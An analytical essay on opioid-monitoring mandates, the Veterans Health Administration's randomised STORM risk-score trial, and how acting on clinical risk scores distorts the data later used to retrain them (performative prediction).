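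Among the opioid patients, opioid-related emergency visits had been rising but fell after the new rules. Visits related to other substances jumped by 11 more per 100,000 patients than in the comparison group, then dropped below their earlier level by March 2022. Nielsen and colleagues conclude that such policies can reduce opioid harm without lasting harm from other drugs.

The controlled comparison is less favourable than that conclusion, because the change in the trend of opioid visits did not differ significantly between the two groups. The fall may therefore have had other causes, such as the pandemic. Among patients with at least four recent prescriptions, who were more likely to be dependent, the researchers found no significant differences of any kind.

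The study also can't detect a move from tablets to heroin, because hospital codes often don't distinguish the two and both count as opioid visits. The temporary rise involved other substances, perhaps because doctors prescribed more pregabalin and other unmonitored pain medicines. Substitution could be rarer or less deadly in Victoria than in the United States, because most Australian opioid deaths involve prescription opioids, police cannot see the monitoring data, and heroin's price there was fairly stable at the time.

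### Fentanyl and the dates of the mandates

The number of US states that require prescribers to check prescription monitoring records rose from two in 2013 to 36 in 2020. Over the same years, overdose deaths doubled as fentanyl spread. Suppose two states each have 10 overdose deaths per 100,000 people. One passes a mandate in 2015, and fentanyl arrives there a year later and raises its rate to 16. Fentanyl doesn't reach the other state until 2019. Anyone who compares the two in 2018 will attribute six extra deaths per 100,000 to the mandate, even if it had no effect.

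Joshi and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure the illicit supply and cannot make causal claims, and their results for other laws suggest that this is a serious problem. In the same model, mandates were associated with 15 percent more opioid deaths, and laws that made naloxone easier to obtain with 16 percent more. Lee and colleagues also found a large increase after naloxone laws, and suggest that people may take more risks when they expect to be rescued. But states were also passing these laws because deaths were rising. If the method can't separate the effect of a naloxone law from the epidemic that prompted it, it probably can't do so for a mandate either. The two papers' results for pain clinic laws also point in opposite directions, with more heroin deaths in one and fewer opioid deaths in the other.

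Lee and colleagues matched states that adopted a policy with states that had similar trends beforehand. Matching works well for differences already visible when a law passes, but it can't correct for fentanyl that arrives a year later.

Staggered adoption creates a separate problem, which can hide real harm or make harm appear where there is none. The standard method compares each state that adopts a law with all the others, including earlier adopters, which are a bad comparison if the law's effect grows over time. The table shows deaths per 100,000 in two hypothetical states where a mandate causes one extra death in its first year, three in its second and six in its third.

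| State | 2012 | 2013 | 2014 | 2015 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mandate from 2013 | 10 | 11 | 13 | 16 |
| Mandate from 2015 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 11 |

Between 2014 and 2015, deaths rise by one in the state with the new mandate and by three in the other. Comparing them implies that the new mandate prevented two deaths, although it caused one. If outcomes depend on past rules, effects would also be expected to build up year after year, so the method is least reliable where the theory's no-memory assumption is wrong.

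Patients who cross state lines further distort these comparisons. Avilova (2021), in *Regulation attenuation*, points out that because states adopted programs at different times, people could avoid monitoring by visiting a neighbouring state without one, and Balestra and colleagues found more prescriptions from out-of-state doctors. If that neighbouring state serves as the comparison, its extra prescriptions make the drop in the monitored state look larger than it was.

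Fentanyl complicates the statistics and also changes the effect of losing a prescription. The same number of people switching to street drugs could have led to many more deaths in 2018 than in 2005. This may partly explain why Joshi and colleagues found an increase in deaths when most of the studies in the 2019 review did not. Fentanyl's influence also falls outside Lee and Zrnic's model of partial performativity, in which outside conditions contribute to the data but do not change the deployed model's effect.

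### A pill that became harder to crush

In 2010 the manufacturer of OxyContin, a long-acting oxycodone tablet, reformulated it to make it harder to snort or inject. The change reached the whole country at once, on a date no state chose and before fentanyl was widespread. It did not involve any lookup, score or decision by a doctor. Researchers could therefore compare places where OxyContin misuse had been high with places where it had been low.

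According to Balestra and colleagues, studies by Alpert, Powell and Pacula (2018) and by Evans, Lieber and Power (2019) found that the new OxyContin tablet reduced misuse of the drug but caused people to switch to other opioids, mainly heroin. Dickson-Gomez and colleagues report that research on the first years after the tablet's introduction found that the opioids involved in overdoses changed, but the total number of overdoses changed little. A longer-term analysis found that overdoses later rose sharply in the areas where OxyContin had been most popular.

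These areas may have differed in other ways, and the later deaths again coincided with the spread of fentanyl. The people most affected were also those who crushed their tablets rather than patients who took them as directed. Still, neither the timing of monitoring laws nor fentanyl easily explains the early switch to heroin, so the switch is good evidence that suddenly losing a familiar opioid can move people to a more dangerous one.

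The finding that some people replace lost prescription opioids with illicit ones is least affected by the timing problem. Patients' own histories, interviews and the OxyContin studies all support it, and each has different weaknesses. The fall in prescribing and prescription misuse after monitoring is also fairly secure, because fentanyl arriving in a state does not directly reduce the number of prescriptions its doctors write. How many deaths the mandates caused, and whether they raised the total at all, is much less certain. *Opioid deprescribing* (Langford and Chiu, 2025) attributes the fact that deaths did not fall with prescribing to both potent synthetic opioids and poor access to pain treatment, but none of these studies can show how many deaths each caused.

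### Whether the past still matters

If claim 1 of the theory is right and past deployments have no lasting effect, a state that repeals its mandate will return to the death rate it would have had without ever passing one. That seems unlikely if former patients have become regular heroin users and dealers have found steady customers.

The most direct test would be to compare states after they repeal a mandate with similar states that never had one. A health system could run a better-controlled test by switching off a risk score at randomly chosen clinics after several years of use. Researchers could also track whether patients stop buying street drugs after their doctors restore a lost prescription. None of the studies above does any of this, because they all examine the introduction of restrictions, not their removal.

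Coffin and colleagues came closest to testing whether restoring a stopped opioid prescription ends heroin use. They counted any restart as a dose increase, and patients with increases had 1.67 times the odds of using heroin more often afterwards, compared with patients on an unchanged dose. If restored prescriptions reliably ended heroin use, we would expect lower odds. But the category also includes patients whose prescriptions had never stopped and whose doses rose by 30 percent or more, perhaps because their pain was getting worse, so the result is inconclusive.

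Drug tolerance is clearer evidence that effects can outlast their cause. A man in Wisconsin told Dickson-Gomez and colleagues that he would use heroin for a week, return to his usual pills, and find that they were no longer enough. His prescription was the same, but his tolerance had risen, so he needed more opioids. Deaths under an old policy are an even simpler case, because a new policy cannot reverse them.

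Some state-level evidence of memory is weaker than it looks. Balestra and colleagues found that heroin deaths jumped after a state introduced its database and then stayed high, but the databases were still running, which could explain why the deaths continued. Lee and colleagues found that the effects of policies generally grew over the following three years. This contradicts a strict reading of the theory, in which a given model always produces the same outcomes, but doctors may have been slow to comply. The delay also doesn't prove that the effects would outlast the policy.

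Some evidence suggests that drug markets can recover. Balestra and colleagues cite Dobkin and Nicosia (2009), who found that disruptions to the methamphetamine supply had largely temporary effects. But those users were waiting for their usual drug to return. A patient who has moved to fentanyl may have no reason to go back to pills that cost more and feel weaker.

None of these studies fitted models with and without memory to the same overdose data, so they don't show which kind predicts better. Dickson-Gomez and colleagues describe simulations that include a form of memory by tracking people who are already dependent. The simulations predicted that monitoring would increase heroin use and overdoses in the short term, and that both would later fall as fewer people started on prescription opioids. Both did increase, but deaths were still rising in 2021, when they passed 100,000 a year. Fentanyl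 could explain the delay, so the failed forecast is stronger evidence against the simulations' assumptions about the drug supply than against including memory.

Claim 1 is therefore false for individual patients, at least over the months or years in which tolerance and drug habits persist. It is probably false for whole states too, but only a repeal or a similar reversal could show how long the effects last. Models with memory are the better starting point. However, Brown and colleagues' convergence guarantee for these models requires the influence of earlier deployments to fade, and these studies don't show that it does for people who have moved to fentanyl.

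## The randomised trial of the Veterans Health Administration's risk score

States chose when to adopt their monitoring laws, and fentanyl reached them at different times, so it is hard to tell how many deaths the laws caused. The VHA avoided this problem in its trial of STORM, its overdose and suicide risk score, by assigning start dates at random. The trial is also the best available test of claim 2, that researchers can study a model apart from the action attached to it, because the VHA changed what a given score required clinicians to do without changing the model.

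### Moving the threshold

In March 2018 the VHA ordered its medical centres to review every patient STORM classed as "very high" risk. At the time, this meant a predicted risk above 16.56 percent, roughly the top 1 percent of patients nationally. In a review, clinicians from several disciplines go over the patient's risk factors, prescriptions and existing safeguards, and can check the state's prescription database. They decide whether to add anything, such as a naloxone kit or a referral to a pain specialist, and record the review in a standard note.

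The trial lowered the threshold to 6.09 percent, which extended both the label and the required review to the top 5 percent. According to *Effect of a Predictive Analytics-Targeted Program in Patients on Opioids* (Strombotne, Legler and colleagues, 2022), all 140 medical centres began with the higher threshold in April 2018. A randomly chosen half switched to the lower one on 12 February 2019, and the rest followed on 13 August.

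| Period | Centres that switched early | Centres that switched late |
| --- | --- | --- |
| April 2018 to February 2019 | Top 1% | Top 1% |
| February to August 2019 | Top 5% | Top 1% |
| August 2019 to March 2020 | Top 5% | Top 5% |

Between February and August 2019, a patient with a predicted risk of 8 percent was therefore due a review at some centres but not others, depending on how the centres had been randomised.

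This is a stepped-wedge design, in which sites adopt the intervention in randomly ordered steps until all of them have it. It suits a health system that plans to introduce a policy everywhere. Its weakness is that most of the data without the intervention come from earlier months, so analysts have to separate the policy's effect from other changes over time. Strombotne and colleagues did so by including a term for each month in their statistical model, along with terms for differences between centres and patients.

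The VHA did not announce the switches. According to *Protocol for evaluating the nationwide implementation of the VA Stratification Tool* (Chinman, Gellad and colleagues, 2019), they were to happen "behind the scenes" so that centres would not know which group they were in. Staff may well have noticed anyway, since the list of patients to review could have grown about fivefold.

Clinicians at every centre could see STORM's percentages throughout. The trial therefore tested the "very high" label together with the required review, not the display of a score or a lookup in a prescription database. The researchers excluded patients above 16.56 percent, who were due a review at every centre, so the trial provides no evidence about them.

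### Patients between the two thresholds

The trial covered 44,042 patients with predicted risks between the two thresholds. Of these, 32,197 entered while their centre used the higher threshold and 11,845 after it had switched to the lower one. The researchers followed them for up to 127 days.

| Outcome | Higher threshold | Lower threshold | Adjusted odds ratio (95% confidence interval) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
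| Case review | 4.2% | 29.8% | 5.13 (3.64–7.23) |
| Opioid overdose | 1.02% | 1.01% | 1.18 (0.81–1.73) |
| Suicide-related event | 0.70% | 0.97% | 0.59 (0.33–1.05) |
| Accidental fall | 6.9% | 7.3% | 1.09 (0.92–1.30) |
| Death from any cause | 6.7% | 6.9% | 0.78 (0.65–0.94) |

Reviews became about seven times as common under the mandate, but 70 percent of the patients it covered did not get one during follow-up. After adjustment, patients under the mandate also received an average of 0.5 more safeguards from a list of ten that included naloxone, a suicide safety plan and addiction treatment.

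Strombotne and colleagues tracked nine kinds of serious adverse event, and none changed significantly. They suggest that reviews may have led clinicians to record more events, which could hide a real decrease.

The lower odds of death attracted the most attention, but they should be interpreted more cautiously than the confidence interval suggests. The trial's registration, ISRCTN's *Evaluation of a Veterans Health Administration tool and policy* (2017), lists serious adverse events as the only primary outcome and does not list death as a secondary one. The researchers added mortality as an exploratory outcome after the trial started. This was sensible because the VHA learns of deaths wherever they occur, but of other events only if a patient uses its facilities.

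The unadjusted death rates were almost equal, so the apparent benefit comes entirely from the statistical adjustment and is only as reliable as the model used to make it. Some adjustment was necessary because the comparison group included everyone already in the risk range on the trial's first day, whereas the mandate group consisted of people who entered the range later. The mandate group had slightly more cancer and less alcohol abuse (27.6 percent, against 34.2 percent). The researchers also stopped following comparison patients when their centre switched, which worked against the mandate by leaving less time to observe deaths among those patients.

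The size of the effect is also hard to believe. Reducing the odds of death by 22 percent would lower a death rate of 6.7 percent to about 5.3 percent, or 14 fewer deaths per 1,000 patients. The mandate led to about 256 extra reviews per 1,000 patients. At the average rate, about 17 of those 256 patients would have died within four months, so the reviews would have had to prevent 14 of those 17 deaths. That is implausible in a group where nearly a fifth had heart failure and 6 to 7 percent had metastatic cancer. At the weak end of the confidence interval, the reviews would have had to prevent about 4 of the 17 deaths, which is more believable.

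The calculation assumes that the mandate worked only through reviews and that reviewed patients had an average risk of death. The label may also have led clinicians to act without a formal review, or centres may have reviewed the sickest patients first. Even so, the mandate probably did not raise mortality in this group and may have lowered it modestly.

### Long-term patients and patients with a new diagnosis

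Two later analyses of the same trial reached opposite conclusions about deaths. *Impact of Mandated Case Review Policy on Opioid Discontinuation and Mortality* (Li, Barr and colleagues, 2023) examined 10,685 patients on long-term opioid treatment whose predicted risk fell between the two thresholds. Overall, 29.1 percent had their opioids discontinued and 9.5 percent died. The mandate lowered the probability of discontinuation by 11.2 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 7.0 to 15.3) and the probability of death by 3.3 points (1.0 to 5.6).

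The effect on discontinuation is surprising, because more than half of the physicians in the 2021 federal survey had reduced or stopped a patient's controlled drugs after a database lookup. The effect may arise because a team review spreads the responsibility for continuing a prescription and leaves a written justification, which would reassure a doctor who fears an investigation. If so, a doctor who sees a high score alone could refuse a prescription that a team would renew after discussing the same score. The finding on deaths does not independently confirm the main result, because many of the same patients were in both analyses.

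Auty, Barr and colleagues (2023) studied 28,251 patients diagnosed with opioid use disorder during the trial, in *Effect of a Veterans Health Administration mandate to case review patients*. The odds of death within 90 days of diagnosis were 1.74 times as high under the expanded mandate (1.06 to 2.87). Serious adverse events did not change significantly. Rastegar reports in *Case Review was Associated with Increased Mortality Among Patients Prescribed Opioids* that 1.4 percent of all these patients died within the 90 days. At that rate, the odds ratio implies very roughly eight additional deaths per 1,000 patients.

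This analysis counted patients as exposed if the centre that diagnosed them had switched to the lower threshold, whether or not anyone reviewed their cases. Some were not candidates for review, because STORM covers only patients with an opioid prescription and the sample included people without a recent one. A summary on a federal patient safety site, AHRQ PSNet's *Effect of a Veterans Health Administration mandate to case review patients* (2023), blurs the distinction between exposure and review by referring to patients whose opioids were discontinued "after case review". The study cannot show that reviews harmed the patients reviewed. If the increase is real, some of it may have occurred because reviews took up staff time that newly diagnosed patients needed. Rastegar suggests a shortage of support for these patients as one explanation, and rapid tapering as another.

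A more basic problem is that the diagnosis came after the mandate and may have depended on it. Randomisation makes the centres comparable, but it does not guarantee that groups of patients formed afterwards will be. Reviewers reading a pain patient's record may recognise opioid use disorder that nobody had diagnosed. If these additional diagnoses went mainly to older and sicker patients, the death rate among diagnosed patients would rise even if the mandate caused no deaths.

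Auty and colleagues also looked at patients who had received an opioid prescription in the 90 days before diagnosis but none in the 90 days after. In this group, the odds of death were 5.87 times as high under the mandate (1.85 to 18.58). This result may not mean that reviews led doctors to stop prescribing and that patients died as a result. The researchers chose the comparison post hoc, and a patient who dies a week after diagnosis cannot refill a prescription, so that patient is counted in this group even if the doctor meant to continue prescribing.

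A made-up example shows how this can distort the comparison. Suppose that 10 in every 1,000 patients die before their next refill, with or without the mandate, and that nobody else dies. Doctors stop prescribing to 290 of the remaining 990 patients at centres without the mandate and to 180 at centres with it, a gap similar to the one Li and colleagues found. The group with no later prescription then has 10 deaths among 300 patients without the mandate (3.3 percent) and 10 among 190 with it (5.3 percent). The odds of death in this group are 1.6 times as high with the mandate, although the mandate did not change the number of deaths.

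A distortion of that size is too small to explain a ratio of 5.87, but the confidence interval extends down to 1.85. The distortion would also be in the opposite direction if the mandate had led doctors to stop more prescriptions in this population. Auty and colleagues' results deserve less weight than the analyses of patients selected by their STORM scores, but they are still a warning because they are consistent with the earlier VHA study that found high death rates soon after patients stopped opioids.

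### A warning in half of the notices

The VHA also randomised the wording of the notice that introduced the reviews. According to Chinman and colleagues, half of the centres were told that if they completed fewer than 97 percent of the required reviews within six months, they would have to write an action plan and accept outside coaching and additional oversight. The other centres received a notice that did not mention these consequences.

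*Randomized Policy Evaluation of the Veterans Health Administration Stratification Tool* (Minegishi, Garrido and colleagues, 2022) found no relationship between the warning and opioid-related adverse events or deaths, although the researchers had expected the warning to reduce serious adverse events. Patients at centres that received the warning were also significantly less likely to get a review. This result was unexpected and may be due to chance. If the effect is real, a few sentences in a memo can change how clinicians respond to a score, even when the model, the threshold and the required action are the same.

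### The VHA's suicide-risk programme

REACH VET, a similar VHA programme, gives some idea of how much to expect from the STORM reviews. Since 2017, it has used a different model to identify the 0.1 percent of patients at each facility with the highest predicted suicide risk. A coordinator alerts each patient's clinician, who reconsiders the treatment and contacts the patient. *Evaluation of the Recovery Engagement and Coordination for Health–Veterans Enhanced Treatment* (McCarthy, Cooper and colleagues, 2021) reports that clinicians had evaluated the care of 87.5 percent of identified patients by December 2018, about three times the review rate in the STORM trial.

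McCarthy and colleagues compared these patients with others just below the cutoff, and both groups with the equivalent groups from before the programme. Patients in the programme completed more appointments and were more likely to have a new suicide safety plan. The share with a documented suicide attempt was 5 percentage points lower than expected, or 2 points before adjustment for age and sex. Deaths over six months did not change.

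*The REACH VET Program and Mortality Outcomes Among Veterans at High Risk* (Dent, Cooper and McCarthy, 2025) extended the follow-up to 24 months and again found no effect on mortality. The hazard ratio was 0.92 for suicide (0.68 to 1.24) and 1.03 for death from any cause (0.95 to 1.12). The suicide result is weak evidence of no effect, because the researchers estimate that detecting a 10 percent difference over a year would require about 1.4 million patients.

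For deaths from all causes, however, the six-month interval runs from 0.93 to 1.15, which excludes a reduction as large as the 22 percent in the STORM trial. The comparison isn't randomised, and REACH VET's patients were about eight years younger on average and at risk for different reasons. But REACH VET reached a far larger share of its patients than STORM did and had no visible effect on mortality, which is another reason to doubt that STORM's reviews prevented a fifth of deaths.

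REACH VET could have only a small effect on the VHA's total number of suicides even if it prevented every suicide among the patients it identified. *Evaluating the accuracy of the Veterans Health Administration's REACH VET* found that the model misses 98.1 percent of patients who die by suicide.

### One model with several distributions

In the STORM trial, the model stayed the same while the threshold changed and reviews became far more common. If the distribution map depends only on the model, θ, centres using the same model in the same month should produce the same distribution of data.

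The clearest difference in the data is in opioid prescriptions, which STORM uses as an input. Li and colleagues found a large drop in discontinuation, with a confidence interval far from zero. Two centres with the same model would therefore supply different patient records for fitting the next one, so Claim 2 is false for STORM. Deaths may also have changed, but that result is fragile. STORM's own label, an overdose or suicide-related event, did not change measurably, and the trial does not establish how much the outcomes STORM predicts depend on the action.

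Hardt and Mendler-Dünner note that the framework does not posit any specific reason for the change in the data, so the map D(θ) can include whatever clinicians do in response to a score. A defender of the theory can therefore reply that the map was never meant to describe a mechanism. However, this defence holds only while clinicians keep responding in the same way, and the VHA changed its policy in the middle of the trial.

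Another reply is to count the threshold as part of the model. In *Statistical Inference under Performativity* (2025), θ can stand for a policy such as a credit score cutoff. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) lets the data depend on predictions after a threshold has turned them into decisions, on the grounds that people usually see the final decision and not the model's parameters. Either approach can represent the move from 16.56 to 6.09 percent, but not the warning in half of the notices, which may have changed how many patients got a review without changing the model or the threshold.

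Perdomo's framework treats a patient's outcome as depending on their record and the prediction revealed about them, and Perdomo describes this as an exact account of how predictions work in health care. STORM is a counterexample if the prediction is the percentage, because two patients with the same record and the same predicted risk of 8 percent could face different requirements. The framework fits if the prediction is instead the label "very high", but that label depends on a threshold that administrators can change without consulting the model's developers.

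The simplest fix is to add a second input to the map, D(θ, π), where π is the policy for acting on the score. The policy includes the threshold, the required action, the means of enforcement and the staff available. The theorems about retraining still hold for any fixed π that meets their conditions, but the sensitivity ε, which bounds how strongly the data respond to the model, now depends on both the model and the policy.

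STORM's two thresholds show why this matters for retraining. Suppose that a group of patients with identical records has an 8 percent risk of an event without a review and a 6 percent risk with one. With the threshold at 16.56 percent, nobody reviews these patients, 8 percent of them have an event, and the retrained model predicts 8 percent again, so the model is stable. With the threshold at 6.09 percent, clinicians review all of them and the rate falls to 6 percent. No stable model exists at this threshold, because the retrained model predicts 6 percent, which is too low to trigger a review, so the rate returns to 8 percent and the cycle repeats.

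*Making Decisions under Outcome Performativity* assumes that a patient's outcome depends only on that patient's own record and the decision made about them, but it may also depend on how many other patients need review. Strombotne and colleagues report that the longer list strained clinicians and led centres to streamline their reviews. A patient with a predicted risk of 20 percent was due a review both before and after the switch, but may have received a shorter one afterwards because there were more patients to review. The trial could not detect this because it excluded such patients. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) illustrates the problem by simulating judges who respond less when an algorithm flags too many cases. In the simulation, the algorithm's measured effect changed with the threshold for flagging a case.

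The VHA sets both its model and the policy for acting on it. Bamboo Health, by contrast, supplies the Overdose Risk Score to states with different checking laws, and to clinics and pharmacies that respond to it differently, so the same version of the score leads to different distributions of outcomes. An estimate of how the score changes outcomes in one state would not necessarily apply in another.

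## How acting on a score changes the data used to retrain it

A health system that retrains an overdose risk score has to use records from patients whose doctors may already have acted on the previous version. Those actions can change whether a patient overdoses, whether the overdose is recorded, whether the patient stays in the data, and what the prescription record contains at the next scoring. Label feedback is a change in recorded outcomes that the deployed model causes and analysts later use to retrain or judge a model.

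### Overdoses that a score prevents or causes

If a doctor responds to a high score with help that works, the data will show a good outcome for a patient with a dangerous history. Vaid, Sawant and colleagues (2022) call this a label inversion in *Real-world usage diminishes validity of Artificial Intelligence tools*. A model retrained on enough of these cases underestimates the risk that patients with such histories would face without the help.

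Ordinary care can also change the data a model learns from, even when no score guides it. Adam, Chang and colleagues (2020), in *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare*, mention a model of pneumonia deaths that associated asthma with lower risk because hospitals had been treating patients with asthma more intensively.

Something similar may have happened with opioid doses in Pennsylvania. In *Static Algorithm, Evolving Epidemic*, Sivaraman, Kwak and colleagues (2025) showed 11 local health officials the output of a model built on the state's prescription database. One official noticed that dose made a negative contribution to the predicted risk of a fatal overdose in the areas shown on the dashboard. The researchers suggest that doctors already take high doses into account, so patients on them overdose less often than they otherwise would. A simpler explanation is that the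 dashboard measured each contribution relative to an average, so an area with low doses would show a negative number even if higher doses raise the risk. The model's scores cannot have caused the pattern, because no clinician had used the model.

STORM is the only randomised trial to test whether acting on an overdose score changes the outcome it predicts. The trial evaluated required case reviews and detected no change in overdoses or suicide-related events.

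### Overdoses that go unrecorded

Strombotne and colleagues warned that the STORM reviews may have increased the recording of adverse events, perhaps by bringing patients into VHA facilities more often. They had no independent count of overdoses, so this is only a plausible hypothesis.

Suppose that 1,000 flagged patients would have 40 overdoses without the score, and that the health system would record 60 percent of them, or 24. Reviews then cut overdoses to 30, but closer contact with patients raises the share recorded to 90 percent, or 27. Overdoses fall by a quarter, while the number of recorded overdoses, which is used as the label, rises by an eighth. A model retrained on these records predicts a risk of 2.7 percent instead of 2.4 percent, although the true risk is now 3 percent and would be 4 percent without the reviews.

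Uneven recording also distorts comparisons between groups. Suppose that another 1,000 patients, whom nobody flagged, also have 30 overdoses, and that the system records 60 percent of these, or 18. The retrained model will rate the flagged patients as one and a half times as risky as the others, which favors flagging them again. *Feedback Loop Failure Modes in Medical Diagnosis* describes how studies of diagnosed cases can reinforce the original bias when some cases are more likely to be diagnosed than others.

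Labels based on treatment are especially vulnerable. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the label in their California models, medication for opioid use disorder, mainly reflects access to treatment and doctors' prescribing habits. Nobody acted on their models, but a health system that deployed and retrained one could give three patients with the same disorder different labels for the wrong reasons:

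- If a doctor responds to a high score by prescribing buprenorphine, the patient becomes a positive case, and the prediction looks correct because the patient got help.
- If the doctor refuses to prescribe any opioid, the patient becomes a negative case.
- If the doctor refers the patient to a methadone clinic, the patient may also become a negative case, because confidentiality rules keep much of the methadone that clinics dispense out of prescription databases.

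### Patients who leave the data

A patient who loses a prescription, or who buys only street drugs, stops generating entries in a prescription database, and that patient's death could be left out of the overdose count. For example, the Pennsylvania model's developers used data on 3,020,748 people with prescriptions, of whom 3,737 died of an overdose within six months. If a patient filled a last prescription in January and died of a fentanyl overdose in September, the January record would count as a case without an overdose because the death came after the six months ended. Deaths that late are a concern because the VHA's study of patients who stopped opioids found that their raised death rates took about three to twelve months to decline.

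One of the Pennsylvania officials made the same objection about people who receive no prescriptions, whom the official considered at greater risk than those in the database. None of the studies of overdose scores counts the patients who leave the data because of a score.

In the same example, suppose doctors dismiss 200 of the 1,000 flagged patients, and these 200 patients, who account for 10 of the 30 overdoses, disappear from the data. The system records 18 of the 20 overdoses among the remaining 800.

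| What happens to the 1,000 patients | Actual overdoses | Patients in the data | Recorded overdoses | Risk that retraining learns |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No score | 40 | 1,000 | 24 | 2.4% |
| Reviews | 30 | 1,000 | 27 | 2.7% |
| Reviews, and 200 dismissed patients disappear | 30 | 800 | 18 | 2.25% |
| The same, but dismissal doubles their overdoses | 40 | 800 | 18 | 2.25% |
| The same, but analysts count them as having no overdose | 40 | 1,000 | 18 | 1.8% |

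If dismissal raises overdoses among the 200 from 10 to 20, it cancels the benefit of the reviews, but the data do not change. The retrained model gives these patients lower scores than it would have if nobody had seen a score, so doctors may stop reviewing patients like them.

Losing patients does not always distort a retrained model. Hardt proved that deployment can change how often each kind of record appears without changing the refitted predictions. The result requires that every kind of record still appears, that the average outcome for each kind stays the same for a given prediction, and that the model is flexible enough to fit each kind separately. Dismissing the patients in the example breaks the second condition, because they overdose more often than patients with similar records who stay. NarxCare's score would also fail the third, since it has only about ten weights to fit every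 prescription history.

### Changes in the prescription record

Refusing a prescription can also change the inputs to the next score. Version 1 of NarxCare's Overdose Risk Score counts a patient's prescribers and pharmacies. If one doctor refuses, the patient may try three others, which would raise the score, or buy heroin instead, which would let it fall. A patient who has heard about the scores might use only one pharmacy to keep the score low.

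The drop in opioid discontinuation in the STORM trial is direct evidence that responding to a score can change the score's inputs. There is no comparable evidence that patients respond to a score by changing how many doctors they visit.

*FairSense* (She, Biswas and colleagues, 2025) had to assume such a response to simulate NarxCare's feedback loop. The simulation combined real hospital records, a substitute risk model, and simulated doctors who prescribed according to a cutoff. Patients with higher scores tended to make more hospital visits afterwards. Across 168 combinations of settings and 1,780 runs, the average gap between men's and women's mean risk scores grew from 0.253 percent to 2.859 percent.

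The choice between two machine learning methods for producing the score explained about 97 percent of the variation in how much the gap grew. The doctors' cutoff and the strength of the patients' response explained very little. The result is therefore hard to apply to NarxCare, which uses neither method. She and colleagues did not check the simulation against real patients or describe retraining the opioid model. Their result shows that a score could diverge between two groups through its inputs alone, but not that NarxCare's score has done so.

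### Changes that no score caused

Data also change for reasons unrelated to a score. When researchers developed the Pennsylvania model, prescription opioids were a main cause of overdose deaths. Sivaraman and colleagues report that a growing share of deaths has since involved illicit synthetic opioids, contaminated street drugs, and mixtures of opioids and stimulants, which a prescription database is less likely to capture. The model was not in use, so its scores did not cause this shift, although database lookups and refused prescriptions may have contributed by pushing some patients towards illicit drugs.

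Recording practices can also change when no one is acting on a score. *Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models* found that the calibration of delirium and sepsis models shifted over time in retrospective data. Their labels came from diagnosis codes assigned at discharge. The researchers suspect that coding changed, but they did not investigate the cause. A kidney injury model labelled from laboratory values would be less vulnerable to coding changes.

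The remedy for one kind of change can make the other worse, so it matters which has occurred. *Optimising Retraining Frequency for a Paediatric Emergency Department Admission Prediction Model* tested retraining on past data, where nobody had acted on the predictions. A fixed model's AUC fell from 0.852 in 2019 to 0.799 in 2024, while weekly retraining kept it at 0.838. But if doctors act on a score, the newest data are also the data it has influenced most. In a simulation with label feedback, Adam and colleagues found that refitting only to the past year's data was one of the worst options, although earlier research had recommended it for adapting to a new hospital record system.

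NarxCare's version 1 performed poorly in a second state. Bamboo Health blamed illicit opioids and the spread of addiction medication. If doctors in that state could see the scores, their responses to them are a third possible cause, and the published results are not enough to separate the three.

Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, propose a way to remove a score's effect from the data. Analysts first estimate how much a treatment changes the outcome. They then use the treatment rates before and after deployment to calculate how many outcomes the score changed. In simulations, the method recovered the model's true accuracy even when a new laboratory test was also changing treatment.

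The method depends on measuring everything that influences both treatment and outcome, which is difficult with opioid patients for the same reasons that tapering studies are difficult. It also corrects for prevented outcomes but not for changes in recording. In the example, analysts who knew that reviews prevented 10 overdoses would add 10 to the 27 recorded and get 37. Without reviews, 40 overdoses would have happened and the system would have recorded 24, so 37 matches neither figure.

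### Simulations of repeated retraining

*A Review of Challenges and Opportunities in Machine Learning for Health* (2018) noted that nobody had yet observed such feedback loops in healthcare, although researchers had described them in predictive policing. Most research since then has used simulations that take real patient records and change the outcomes according to fixed rules.

Adam and colleagues simulated a self-fulfilling prediction of death, using records of 31,269 intensive care stays. When a model wrongly predicted that a patient would die, the simulated doctor switched to palliative care and the patient died. The researchers then retrained the model on these outcomes and tested it on other patients, whose outcomes they had not altered. Its false positive rate started at 20 percent and rose with each update.

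The AUC of a logistic regression model barely changed, because the model still ranked patients in roughly the same order even as it raised its estimates for many who would have survived. A real hospital would find this increase hard to detect, because it could compare the predictions only with the altered outcomes.

This result rests on the extreme assumption that every patient the model wrongly flags then dies. About 10 percent of the patients died in the original data, so a group of 1,000 would include about 900 survivors. At a false positive rate of 20 percent, the model would wrongly flag 180 of those 900, and the number of deaths would rise from about 100 to 280. Adam and colleagues call this a worst-case analysis, and they found that the false positive rate rose more slowly when doctors sometimes overruled the model.

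Vaid and colleagues mainly simulated the opposite effect, in which doctors prevent the predicted deaths. They divided intensive care records into ten periods and retrained the model after each, setting its cutoff to catch 90 percent of deaths. In the mildest scenario, doctors prevented 5 percent of the deaths that the model correctly predicted. After one retraining, the AUC fell from 0.82 to 0.74 and specificity from 0.44 to 0.27. Performance roughly levelled off after two or three rounds, and the retrained models tended to underestimate risk.

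That is a large loss from a small amount of prevention, and another assumption may explain part of it. Vaid and colleagues also assumed that 1 percent of the patients whom the model correctly predicted to survive would die of neglect. If 100 of 1,000 patients would otherwise die, doctors prevent four or five of those deaths and neglect causes about four new ones. The new deaths occur among patients who looked safe, so a model that must catch 90 percent of deaths has to flag many more people.

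Acting on one model's predictions can also change the labels used to train another. In a second simulation, Vaid and colleagues deployed a model that predicted kidney injury and then trained a new model to predict death. When doctors prevented half of the correctly predicted kidney injuries, 185 of the 1,074 deaths in the new model's training data disappeared, and the model's AUC fell from 0.86 to 0.83. The VHA could face this problem because STORM's reviews can include a suicide safety plan, and REACH VET predicts suicide in the same population.

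The two teams disagree about how well it works to exclude some patients from the data before retraining. Adam and colleagues got nearly ideal results by excluding every patient the model had flagged. Vaid and colleagues found that excluding the patients whose predictions doctors had acted on did not restore specificity. For an overdose score, such exclusions would remove many of the patients whose risk matters most.

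### A real score rebuilt on data it had influenced

The closest real case is SPARRA, a national risk score in Scotland that predicts emergency hospital admissions rather than opioid risk. General practitioners have had access to version 3 since about 2013. In *Development and assessment of a machine learning tool for predicting emergency admission*, Liley, Bohner and colleagues (2024) built version 4 from the records of 4.8 million residents between 2013 and 2018. Any effect that version 3 had on doctors' decisions is therefore in version 4's training data.

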